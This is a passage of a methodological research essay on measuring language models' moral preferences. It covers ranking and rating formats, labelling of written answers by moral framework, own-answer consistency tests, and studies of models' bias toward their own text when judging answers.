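where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are one unit apart and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. With variances of 2, the same gap in means produces only 69%. Bradley-Terry would treat the second case as a smaller difference in strength, whereas a Thurstonian model can attribute it to uncertainty, provided there are enough comparisons with other outcomes to separate the two.

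All of these methods hide some of what happened in the individual choices.

A 15–15 tie between two outcomes could mean that the model finds them equally good, that its answer depends on details the researcher left out, or that it always picks the option listed first and the researcher swapped the order halfway through. Neutral answers can be very common when researchers allow them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that between 48% and 100% of answers about which value a model preferred, depending on the model, were "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers left those answers out of their rankings because so many ties would have made a ranking impossible. The rankings therefore describe only the cases in which a model chose one value over the other.

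A language model's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose care beats utilitarian 20–10, utilitarian beats libertarian 20–10, and libertarian beats care 20–10. Each outcome wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts 15–15 for every pair. The result looks like indifference, although the language model had a clear favourite in each pair. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, counts cycles among sets of three films and compares the number with the one in four that coin flips would produce. It also tests whether the fitted strengths predict held-out comparisons.

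**Strength of preference.** The size of a Bradley-Terry gap reflects how reliably a model chooses one option over another, which may have little to do with how much better it considers that option. If a model picks care over utilitarian in all 30 tries because it considers care very slightly better, care looks overwhelmingly stronger. The estimated strength of an option that wins every comparison grows without limit unless the researcher adds a constraint. Bradley-Terry also leaves out the size of each preference when it combines results across dilemmas. In the first example's ten dilemmas, it gives U a strength of 6 and C a strength of 4 because U won six times, regardless of the 20-point losses.

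A model may also have no single order of preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings predict models' choices better than one. Its four sets of comparisons included dilemmas in which a self-driving car must sacrifice someone. A model might, for example, decide some of those cases by age and others by whether the person was crossing legally. A single set of scores would blend the two rules into an order that the model never used.

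### How the number of options changes the result

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, gave models 1,079 everyday dilemmas, each with six actions representing six moral foundations from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity (roughly, purity and respect for sacred things). The models saw the actions one at a time and said whether they would take them. They also chose which action to take from every pair, every set of three and all six. They were not asked which action was most moral.

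Here are the results for GPT-4o. The middle column averages each foundation's results against the other five.

| Foundation | Accepted when shown alone | Average win rate in pairs | Chosen from all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 72% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 44% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 54% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 48% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 59% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 24% | 4% |

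Fairness ranked fifth when GPT-4o was given each action alone and first when it was given all six. The correlation between those two rankings was 0.26. The rankings from pairs and from the full list had a correlation of 0.94, although care and fairness swapped the top two places. Llama-3-70b changed even more. When shown them alone, it accepted authority actions 70% of the time, less often than care, liberty or sanctity actions. From the full list, it chose authority actions most often, 37% of the time.

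Jotautaitė and colleagues interpret such changes as a lack of consistency, which seems too strong for the sanctity result. A model can accept an action as good enough but not choose it from a list because another option is better, just as a person can find a restaurant acceptable and still rarely choose it over five others.

Even the swap between care and fairness doesn't have to be inconsistent. A model could rank care above fairness in 60 of 100 dilemmas and fairness above care in the other 40. Suppose a liberty option is then added, and the model ranks it above care in 30 of those 60 dilemmas but never above fairness in the other 40. Fairness now leads with 40 first choices, against 30 each for care and liberty, although the model still ranks care and fairness in the same order in every dilemma.

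Some of the results with three options are harder to explain. GPT-4o preferred loyalty to care in 13% of dilemmas, but chose loyalty in 24% when authority was also an option. A consistent model couldn't choose loyalty more often after an option was added, because whenever loyalty beats both care and authority, it also beats care alone. GPT-3.5, Claude-3 and Claude-3.5 show the same pattern. Perhaps the models answered more randomly with three options, since most of the shares are fairly close to a third. However, GPT-4o chose loyalty only 4% of the time from all six options, so longer lists don't simply make the answers more random. The team may also have made a mistake in running or counting the three-option test.

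The wording of the actions may also have mattered. GPT-4o wrote them, and some moral foundations fit some dilemmas badly. In a dilemma about a security flaw in a company's software, the sanctity action is to halt all projects and assign everyone to "cleansing" the code. A model could reject that action for being impractical rather than for appealing to sanctity.

### Ratings and rankings of people's values

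Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared rankings with ratings using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. The survey listed 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. In the ranking version, people chose the three most desirable qualities and the three least important, then picked the most desirable and the least important from those groups. In the rating version, they graded each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

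*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a longer report on the experiment, gives the figures for parents: 655 ranked the qualities and 318 rated them. The two groups' average orders were almost the same (rank correlation 0.97), with honesty first and acting "like a child should" last in both. The report also gives a small real example of top places and averages disagreeing. More parents put responsibility in their top three than obedience (34.2% against 31.6%), but obedience had a slightly higher average rank score (2.38 against 2.35).

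Each parent used only one format, so the near-perfect match doesn't show that individual parents were consistent. Earlier studies reviewed in the report found much weaker agreement for individuals than for group averages, mainly because people can give several values the same rating.

The relationship between the values also differed by format. In the rankings, qualities linked to independent thinking and to obedience were at opposite ends of one scale. In the ratings, parents who rated one group highly also tended to rate the other highly, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers suspected that some parents gave high ratings to everything. But rankings create some opposition automatically, because moving one quality up pushes another down.

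Both effects could appear in tests of language models. GPT-4.1 gave the authored outcomes an average score of 82.6 and DeepSeek-R1 gave them 78.6, so a higher score for care from GPT-4.1 may only reflect its higher scores overall. Subtracting each model's average before comparing models would remove that difference. In a forced ranking, the five ranks add up to 15, so a model that moves care up has to move another option down, even if it would score both highly.

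The survey researchers judged the two formats by how well parents' education, income and other characteristics predicted their preference for independence over obedience. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings, which the researchers took as support for rankings. A language model has no schooling or income, but researchers could test whether its ranks or its scores better predict the outcomes it writes itself. O'Doherty and colleagues' unpublished data might already allow that comparison.

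## How a written answer is converted into a set of values

To test whether a model's ranks or its scores better predict what it writes, researchers have to turn the writing into numbers, usually in four steps. First, the model writes an answer. The researcher then keeps the answer whole, summarises it, or splits it into sentences or reasons. Next, a person, a language model or a classifier (a smaller program trained on labelled examples) labels the text with moral frameworks or values. Finally, the researcher averages the labels over many answers to get a value profile.

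Each step can change the result. A labeller who reads the parts of the drought plan separately could reasonably label the lease of the farm's water "libertarian", the guaranteed drinking ration "deontological" and the use of volunteers "care". One who reads the plan as a whole could also reasonably give it the single label "utilitarian", since nearly everyone ends up better off.

### Reasons before and after a decision

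The labels depend on what the model writes and on whether it gives its reasons before or after deciding. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave dozens of models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two people or groups. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step and then chose, while in the other it chose first and then explained its choice.

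Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then labelled the reasons using MoralLens, the team's list of 16 common reasons. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as equal. The team subtracted the deontological share of reasons from the consequentialist share, so a score of 1 means all the reasons were consequentialist and −1 means all were deontological.

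| | Reasons after deciding | Reasons before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological share | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| The same, when the groups differ by age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| The same, when they differ by gender | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| How often the model saves the larger group | 64% | 79% |

If every reason is either consequentialist or deontological, about 62% of the reasons are consequentialist when the model explains its decision afterwards and about 53% when it reasons first. Reasoning first therefore still produces slightly more consequentialist than deontological reasons on average across all the dilemmas, although the gender dilemmas lean deontological. In their abstract, however, Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before a decision as favouring deontological principles.

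In the last row, models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often. This may be partly because of how the team labels reasons. It counts "egalitarianism" as deontological, yet models that often cited it also tended to save the larger group. This makes sense, because if every life counts equally, five lives outweigh one. A value profile based on reasons could therefore show a model becoming less consequentialist while its choices become more consequentialist.

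The two conditions differed in the name of a prompt section as well as in order. Models kept reasoning first when the section was called "Scratchpad", so the team renamed it "Reasoning" in the decide-first condition. The team also checked Gemini's labels against human ones only for reasoning written before a decision. Gemini did well on these, with an F1 score of 0.82 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels), but whether it labels explanations written after a decision equally well is unknown.

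O'Doherty and colleagues asked the models for an outcome but don't say whether the models also justified it. If a justification followed the outcome, it could have made the answers look more utilitarian. Labelling the outcome alone would avoid this problem.

### Splitting the text

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people.

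The framework with the most points changed between one step and the next 55 to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Only 16 to 18% of answers had the same leading framework in all four steps. A researcher who labels only the final judgment will therefore often get a different framework from one who labels the reasoning. Summarising an answer can also change which framework it gets. A two-sentence summary of the drought plan might keep the lease and the ration but drop the volunteers, who are the clearest sign of care.

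All three models in the main comparison became more utilitarian at the third step. Huang and colleagues had left words such as "duties", "consequences" and "virtues" out of the instructions to avoid suggesting a framework. But the third instruction told the models to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have prompted the models to weigh costs and benefits. If such a neutral phrase can have that effect, the word "outcome" probably can as well.

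### Choosing a labeller

People often disagree about moral labels, and so do models. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five language models labelled texts by moral foundation, and their agreement was acceptable only for care and harm. Human raters also struggled with the foundations on which the models agreed least. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which uses more than 250,000 human labels, treats such disagreement as useful information. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and which label is most likely, instead of counting votes.

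Labellers can also apply a label too often. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), researchers counted 73 of 150 test passages (49%) as moralising, but language models applied that label to 59%. The choice of method can matter even more. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) applied five labelling methods to the same answers, and the share of answers with more than one value ranged from 0.3% to 95.7%.

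The result also depends on how a label is defined. In Choi and colleagues' study of moral alternatives, human-written alternatives scored slightly higher on the deontological checklist than on the utilitarian one. The deontological average includes 85.6 for not carelessly sacrificing anyone's basic rights, which many utilitarians would also want, and 67.8 for resting on a duty and not merely on expected results. The second item is much more distinctively deontological, and if the checklist had contained only that item, the deontological score would have been lower than the utilitarian one.

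Researchers usually check a model's labels against human labels, but it is easy to score well on some measures of agreement. Huang and colleagues compared how the model and three trained annotators divided 100 points among five frameworks, and report an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. If the model gave the frameworks 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, an annotator who gave each one 20 points without reading the text would still score 0.82.

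A labeller should not see the expected answer either. Huang and colleagues used a formula to score how consistently a text sticks to one framework, and the scores had a correlation of 0.961 with a model's ratings of the text's coherence. However, the model had seen the framework labels and had been told to give low ratings to texts that switched frameworks. Human raters, who saw no labels, gave consistent and inconsistent texts the same average rating, about 81 out of 100. The team acknowledges the circularity in the model's ratings and doesn't treat the correlation as independent support.

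### Averaging the labels

If an answer gives several reasons, the researcher must decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a model defends its choice first by the number of lives saved, then by equality, and finally by the need to protect the vulnerable. MoralLens classifies the first reason as consequentialist and the other two as deontological. With equal weights, the answer is 33% consequentialist. Samway and colleagues give the second reason half the weight of the first, and the third reason one-third the weight of the first, which makes the answer 55% consequentialist. If only the first reason counts, the answer is 100% consequentialist.

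Averaging over many answers can hide differences between them, just as averaging over several models can. A model could have a profile of 75 for utilitarian and 75 for care because all its answers combine the two, or because it writes purely utilitarian answers about budgets and purely caring ones about families, with each answer rating 100 on one framework and 50 on the other. Publishing the profile of each answer would let readers tell these cases apart.

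### Fit ratings and approval

O'Doherty and colleagues let one answer rate high on several frameworks. In other formats, rating an answer higher on one framework means rating it lower on another. Here is the made-up profile of the drought plan in three formats.

| Format | Utilitarian | Care | Deontological | Virtue | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 0 to 100 | 80 | 70 | 45 | 40 | 20 |
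| 100 points to divide | 31 | 27 | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| One label only | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The second row is the first scaled down to add up to 100. If a model wrote ten plans like this one, a researcher who allowed only one label per plan would report that all ten were utilitarian and none were care, even though the utilitarian score led by only ten points in each. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) takes a middle course for some categories by letting annotators select several principles when more than one matters.

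Separate ratings keep more detail, but they also let a labeller rate everything highly. O'Doherty and colleagues' averages, scaled to add up to 100, are 25 for utilitarian, 23 for care, 20 for deontological, 19 for virtue and 13 for libertarian. This looks more like a blend of frameworks than a clearly utilitarian profile.

A text's fit rating and its morality score can differ widely. The drought outcome in which holders of water rights sell at any price might get 95 for libertarian fit and only 55 for morality. A model could also give its own plan 80 for utilitarian fit without endorsing utilitarianism. It might have chosen the plan to keep a promise to every household, and the plan happened to help the most people.

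O’Doherty and colleagues report approval for one set of texts and fit for the other.

| Text | How moral is it? | How well does it fit each framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the models were given | Reported | Not reported |
| Outcomes the models wrote | Not reported | Reported |

Their comparison therefore changes both the text and the question. Either change could have moved utilitarian from third place to first.

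### The missing baseline

Fit ratings for the authored options could change how we interpret the written answers' averages of 77.0 for utilitarian and 60.5 for virtue. Suppose the same models rated all 90 authored options, and the averages were 70 for utilitarian and 45 for virtue. The written answers would then score 7 points above the average option for utilitarian and 15.5 points above it for virtue, so the models' own writing would lean towards virtue. If the options averaged 50 on both, the models' writing would lean towards utilitarian.

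The most useful comparison would be with the options each model ranked first. If those options averaged about 77 for utilitarian and 60 for virtue, the outcomes the models write would be similar in kind to the ones they choose, and the mismatch would largely disappear.

The published utilitarian ratings vary so little that the models may be rating nearly any sensible outcome as fairly utilitarian, with a score in the high seventies. Their standard deviation is 4.6, compared with 8.5 to 9.3 for the other four frameworks, and no theme's average is more than 4% from the overall average. The ratings would also vary little if the models' answers about healthcare, climate and national security really were equally utilitarian.

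A good test would mix the authored options with model and human answers to the same dilemmas, hide who wrote each text, and have the same labellers rate them all in random order. The labellers should include people and models that wrote none of the answers. A model's ratings of its own text are weak evidence, because a model that tends to describe good plans by their benefits may also look for benefits when it labels a plan.

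To test the effect of the word "outcome", the researchers could ask models for "the most moral outcome" in half the runs and "the most moral thing to do" in the other half. If the same labellers gave much higher virtue or deontological ratings to answers to the second wording, the original wording would explain at least part of the utilitarian result.

### Answers that combine several frameworks

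Written answers would probably differ from the authored options even with a proper baseline, because a model writing freely can combine several frameworks in one plan.

Choi and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much this freedom matters. It contains 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and the rest about conflicts that an AI system might face at work. Each dilemma began with two options, and the team added a compromise and an alternative that reframes the conflict. People chose one of the two additions in about 60% of dilemmas. A test with only the original pair would have recorded a preference between two options that most people would not choose if they had the other two.

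On average, 15 models chose one of the additions in 41% of dilemmas when people had written them and in 82% when GPT-5 had. Human participants did so in 60% and 62%, respectively. The two sets of dilemmas were different, so the gap between the models' figures may not be entirely due to authorship. It is still another reason to include people among the labellers, because models may respond to model-written text differently from people.

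The prompt also encouraged compromise, since its instructions were to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and likely to resolve the conflict. When the team asked 12 of the models only about ethics, those models still chose one of the additions in 41 to 69% of dilemmas, depending on the model.

Adding options changed the values the models appeared to hold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each option with up to three of 16 values. In the film-based dilemmas, the two additions raised wisdom's share of the values in GPT-5's choices by 8.4 percentage points and lowered freedom's share by 7.1. The team defines wisdom as sound judgment and careful consideration of consequences, which fits almost any compromise.

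Sixty-one online raters with university degrees compared pairs of alternatives for quality. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each source won.

| Written by | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Reframed: overall | Reframed: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
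| Qwen 3.5 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |

Raters clearly preferred the models' alternatives overall, but some of that preference may come from the models' fluent prose. The raters were native English speakers, while the human writers only needed good English and covered at least 15 dilemmas in a typical session of about two hours.

The models' lead was much less consistent on feasibility. GPT-5's reframed alternatives were the most popular overall but did only slightly better than people's on feasibility, and Qwen's did worse. Expert evaluators found a similar trade-off. They rated GPT-5's reframed alternatives higher than Claude's for changing the structure of the dilemma (90.0 to 77.5 out of 100) but lower for being realistic within the scenario (79.5 to 86.5).

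This matters for value profiles because being unrealistic doesn't lower a plan's fit rating. The money and volunteers assumed in the drought plan may even raise its ratings for utilitarian and care. A researcher could ask labellers to rate feasibility too, or tell the model that the town can afford only one of the measures and see which one it keeps.

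## Whether a model chooses its own answer over the alternatives

In the drought case, ranking the care outcome first doesn't conflict with writing the lease-and-repair plan, because the plan wasn't on the list. The best outcome on a list is usually not the best one possible.

If the researcher adds the plan to the list as a sixth outcome and the model still ranks care first, the model contradicts itself, because it earlier offered the plan as the most moral outcome. Detecting this contradiction doesn't require converting the plan into a value profile, so labelling errors can't cause it. Researchers can check for it with an *own-answer test*, in which they show a model its earlier written answer beside authored options and ask it to choose.

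It may be harmless for a model to choose an alternative over its own answer once. The model wrote its plan before it saw the care outcome, and people also drop their own suggestion when they hear a better one. It would be harder to explain why a model repeatedly wrote one kind of outcome and then chose another kind over it.

O'Doherty and colleagues don't report an own-answer test, which would help interpret their results. If their models had chosen their own outcomes over the care options, the scores and the written answers would be compatible.

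### The STONIC experiment

STONIC, the August 2026 study that compared five labelling methods, includes the most extensive test of whether a model chooses its own answer over the alternatives. Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing sets.

| Set | Situations | Authored options per situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePortrait | 104 | 5 | Long descriptions of social situations |
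| AIRiskDilemmas | 3,000 | 2 | Conflicts over AI policy and the use of AI systems |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 | 2 | Everyday personal and practical decisions |
| MoralChoice | 680 | 2 | Short choices between two actions |

The study covered 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they included versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Twenty configurations were instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, and 15 were base models, trained only to continue text. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

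Each configuration had four tasks.

1. It rated each authored option on its own by saying how similar the option was to its "own thoughts", in six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
2. It chose between two authored options, picking the one "closer to what you would do or endorse". The team asked twice, with the order reversed.
3. It wrote a concise answer "describing what should be done and why", without seeing any options.
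4. It chose between that written answer and each authored option. The wording was the same as in the second task, and the team again used both orders.

None of these prompts is a request for the "most moral" outcome. "What should be done" is close, but a model could reasonably reply with practical advice that has little to do with morality.

In the own-answer test, a comparison scores +1 if the model picks its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picks the authored option in both, and 0 if its pick changes with the order. The result is the average over all comparisons. A model that always picked the first text would get exactly 0, and one that picked at random would get about 0.

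Seventeen configurations met all the team's conditions for a reliable result, including usable replies in at least 80% of cases in every set. All 17 preferred their own answers, with a median of 0.790. Results ranged from 0.508, for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, to 0.932, for AVIBE, a model from the Russian company Avito.

Another seven configurations gave enough replies for an estimate but didn't meet every condition. Six of them also preferred their own answers. The estimate for the seventh, YandexGPT 5 Lite, was −0.08, too close to zero to show a preference either way.

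### How often the models' own answers lost

A result of 0.790 means that wins exceeded losses by 79 percentage points. At one extreme, the model never chose the authored option in both orders, so it chose its own answer in 79% of comparisons and changed its pick in the other 21%. At the other, its pick never changed with the order, so it chose its own answer in 89.5% and the authored option in 10.5%. For the lowest result, 0.508, losses could range from none to almost a quarter of the comparisons.

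Those losses matter most here because they are the only cases in which a model's written answer might contradict its choice. The averages don't show how many losses there were, or whether the models' answers kept losing to the same kind of option.

An average over pairs also doesn't show whether an answer beat every alternative. A ValuePortrait answer that beats four options and loses to the fifth averages 0.6, even though the model judged the fifth option better. In the sets with two options, a model's answers could win 85% of their comparisons and still beat both options in only 70% of situations, if each comparison they failed to win was in a different situation. To find out whether the written answer is the model's top choice, researchers would need to report how often it beat all the options.

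Even so, the preference is large and appears in models from several developers. It is also stronger than the link between ratings and choices in the same study. Among the ten configurations that met the team's conditions for that comparison, the median rate of choosing the higher-rated option was about 73%, with ties in the ratings counted as half.

The team had usable data on ratings and choices for 17 configurations, and all 17 chose the higher-rated option more often than chance in each of the four sets. Seven of them still failed at least one of the conditions for a reliable result.

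### Different values in the written answers

Chetvergov and colleagues also calculated profiles of Schwartz's ten values from the ratings, the choices and the written answers, and compared the order of the values within each model.

| Profiles compared | Median rank correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and written answers | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
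| Ratings and written answers | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |

As in the 2025 result for moral frameworks, the two profiles based on authored options agree more closely with each other than either does with the written answers. Yet most of these models preferred their own answers. A model can evidently choose its own answer over the options it favours even when that answer has a different value profile, as one would expect if the best outcome wasn't on the list.

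Part of the difference between the correlations comes from the method. The profiles for ratings and choices both use labels for the same authored options, so if a labeller wrongly marks an option as "tradition", both profiles shift similarly. The written answers are new texts with their own labelling errors, so their profile would probably match the other two less well even if the model's values were identical in all three tasks.

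On average, achievement ranked tenth in the models' ratings, ninth in their choices and fourth in their written answers. The models may favour achievement more when they write freely. But asking what should be done tends to produce plans, and a labeller could mistake planning for valuing achievement.

The labels were a serious weakness. The main labelling method found none of the ten values in 47% of the written answers. One of the other four methods ranked universalism first, while the main method ranked it ninth. When three people labelled 200 of the answers, they agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No configuration had enough labelled answers in all four sets to meet the team's standard, so Chetvergov and colleagues treat the profile correlations as descriptive. The own-answer results don't depend on these labels because they come directly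 from the models' choices.

In one ValuePortrait situation, the three tasks gave different results. GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, gave its highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to a response about personal growth and building a support network. In the pairwise choices, a different response beat each of the four others in both orders. The model's written answer recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

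The rating and the choices seem to conflict, because they concern the same responses. But the prompts differed slightly, and a response can be most "like me" without being the best thing to do. Whether the written answer conflicts with the choices depends on whether GLM-4.7 would pick the attorney's advice or the winning response if it saw both. The study has no own-answer result for this model.

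The order of the options also affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. The models picked the first text between 39% and 66% of the time, depending on the configuration. Asking in both orders keeps this effect from being mistaken for a preference for one of the texts.

### Other reasons to pick one's own answer

A model that applies the same values when writing and choosing should usually pick its own answer. But it could also do so for other reasons, and several features of the STONIC test favoured that answer.

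The wording of the choice may favor a model's own answer. The models had to pick the text closer to what they "would do or endorse", and each had just written what it thought should be done, so its own answer was almost the literal reply to the question. Asking which outcome is more moral would reduce this problem.

The written answers also included reasons, because the prompt asked what should be done "and why", and the team used the complete answers in the comparison. The authored options in MoralChoice are short descriptions of actions. A model might prefer its own answer because it is better explained, and might prefer someone else's answer just as much if it included equally good reasons.

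A model's written answer can also be a compromise that is better than both of the conflicting options. The model would then be choosing the better solution, so its choice would not show that it favors answers because it wrote them.

Choi and colleagues had people and GPT-5 write alternative answers, which give a rough idea of how much authorship matters. The table shows how often different models chose these alternatives.

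| Who chose | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% | 45.1 |
| Eight other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.8 |
| Six open-weight models | 34.5% | 75.1% | 40.6 |

GPT-5 chose its own alternatives twice as often as human ones. But models that hadn't written any of the alternatives showed nearly the same difference, so only about four or five points of the gap seem specific to GPT-5. The rest could be because GPT-5's alternatives were better, or because all these models prefer polished model-written text. Human participants showed almost no gap, which makes quality a less convincing explanation, although they judged a different set of dilemmas.

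In STONIC, three Qwen2.5 models qualified in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised their own-answer results from 0.51 to 0.80, from 0.57 to 0.77 and from 0.72 to 0.82. It is similarly unclear here whether the tuned models have more consistent values or just write better answers. Three pairs are also too few to establish a general effect.

### Bias towards a model's own text

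When language models judge text, they may favour what they wrote themselves, a tendency called *self-preference*. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found this tendency when models judged summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. If recognition causes the preference, a model could choose its own answer over the alternatives because it recognises the style, whatever the answer recommends.

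A model that writes the best answer should prefer it even without bias, but early measurements did not account for this. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that researchers who ignore quality may find self-bias only because the other models wrote worse answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with correct answers and found that strong models preferred their own answers mostly when those answers were right. But when strong models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer.

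Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer when a rival's answer was better. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was making ordinary mistakes on a hard question rather than favouring itself.

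For example, when Qwen2.5-72B had answered a question wrongly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one. When another model's wrong answer replaced its own, it gave that answer about a 43% chance. Only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own.

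This is a good reason to be cautious about STONIC's 0.790, which was measured without such a control. But the 10.4% doesn't carry over directly to moral dilemmas. The control removed nearly 99% of self-preference in mathematics but only 68% in a test of truthfulness. Roytburg and colleagues also needed to know which answers were worse. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so researchers can't identify the cases in which a model wrongly prefers its own outcome.

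Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models did. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

These results suggest that the judges weren't mainly responding to their own name or identity. Related models probably share writing habits, but they may also favor similar medical advice. A model that favors a treatment will recommend it and then rank it highly. This counts as bias in a medical test, but in a test of moral values, researchers hope to find that a model prefers its own answer for its content. They therefore need to separate content from style.

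### Separating content from style

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, came closest to doing this. They gave models long passages with multiple-choice questions. Each model picked an answer and wrote a short explanation, then judged both against another model's. The analysis focused on cases where the judge had answered wrongly and the other model correctly.

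In one experiment, another model replaced two words of each judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges then became worse at recognising their own text and picked the correct rival more often. Mistral-Small-24B, for instance, picked the rival 34% of the time instead of 27%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered texts, and the same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Small features of a model's wording therefore seem to account for some self-preference.

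Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's explanation, so that both texts were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall further. They interpret this to mean that once the style was the same, the judge relied on which answer it agreed with. They call this "shared belief". In a moral version, the model would prefer outcomes that fit its values.

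A third experiment points the other way. The judge chose between its own wrong answer, paired with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct answer, paired with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the rival's answer. They may have favored their own style, but the swap also replaced a good argument for the wrong answer with a good one for the correct answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

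*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference by comparing a judge's scores with separate judgments of quality. It also found that changing a text's style reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Style and content both seem to matter, but these studies don't show how much each would contribute in a moral dilemma.

### Writing an answer and then checking it

The own-answer test is also a special case of testing whether a model's judgment of an answer agrees with what it wrote. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the two agree. Its opening example is ChatGPT, which in September 2023 correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

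One of their tasks has almost the same structure as the own-answer test. A model rewrites a sentence to be more humorous, then sees the original and the rewrite in random order and picks the more humorous one. GPT-4 picked its rewrite (or, for other styles, the matching text) 94% of the time. If a model picks the original, either the rewrite failed or the later judgment did, and the result alone doesn't show which. The same ambiguity arises when a model picks an authored outcome over the one it stated as most moral.

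GPT-4 averaged only 76% over five tasks, against 50% for guessing. It scored 95% on factual questions but 52% on a task about following the right one of two conflicting instructions. All these models are now old, so the variation between tasks matters more than the percentages themselves. A model that recognises its own correct answer to a trivia question might still judge its own moral advice inconsistently.

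For the factual questions, the model wrote both a correct and a misleading answer, and then had to pick the correct one. Since it had written both, it couldn't identify the correct one by recognizing its own style. A moral version could ask a model to write the most moral outcome and a tempting but less moral one of the same length, and later ask which is more moral.

Li and colleagues also raised the consistency of a small model, Alpaca-30B, from 60% to 93% by training it on cases in which its responses agreed with each other. This didn't require anyone to judge which answers were right. If a developer did the same with moral dilemmas, the model might choose its own answers almost every time, whatever values they expressed.

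#### Checking more than the top answer

A model that picks its own answer over the alternatives is consistent about one outcome, but it could still rank all the others inconsistently. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a stricter measure. For many possible answers, it compared how likely a model was to write the answer with how strongly the model said "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. A consistent model should order the answers similarly both ways.

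Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, often did not choose its own answer over the alternatives. Its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it answered no. For questions of this type, the correlation between its scores for writing an answer and for checking it was 0.76, partly because correct answers scored higher than wrong ones on both. Among correct answers alone, the correlation was 0.55 for these questions and 0.19 for trivia questions.

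Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank answers in the same order when checking them as when writing them. This raised the correlation by about 0.32 on average, but sometimes greatly reduced performance. For example, Gemma-2-2B became much worse at producing correct answers to trivia questions.

Their measure is almost suited to comparing a model's rankings with its written answers. In the drought case, it would test whether the outcomes a model is most likely to write are also the ones it ranks highest, including those in second and third place. The calculation works for answers of a word or two, but the probability of a whole paragraph depends heavily on its length and exact wording. A lengthy care outcome could therefore look unlikely even if the model often recommends something equivalent.

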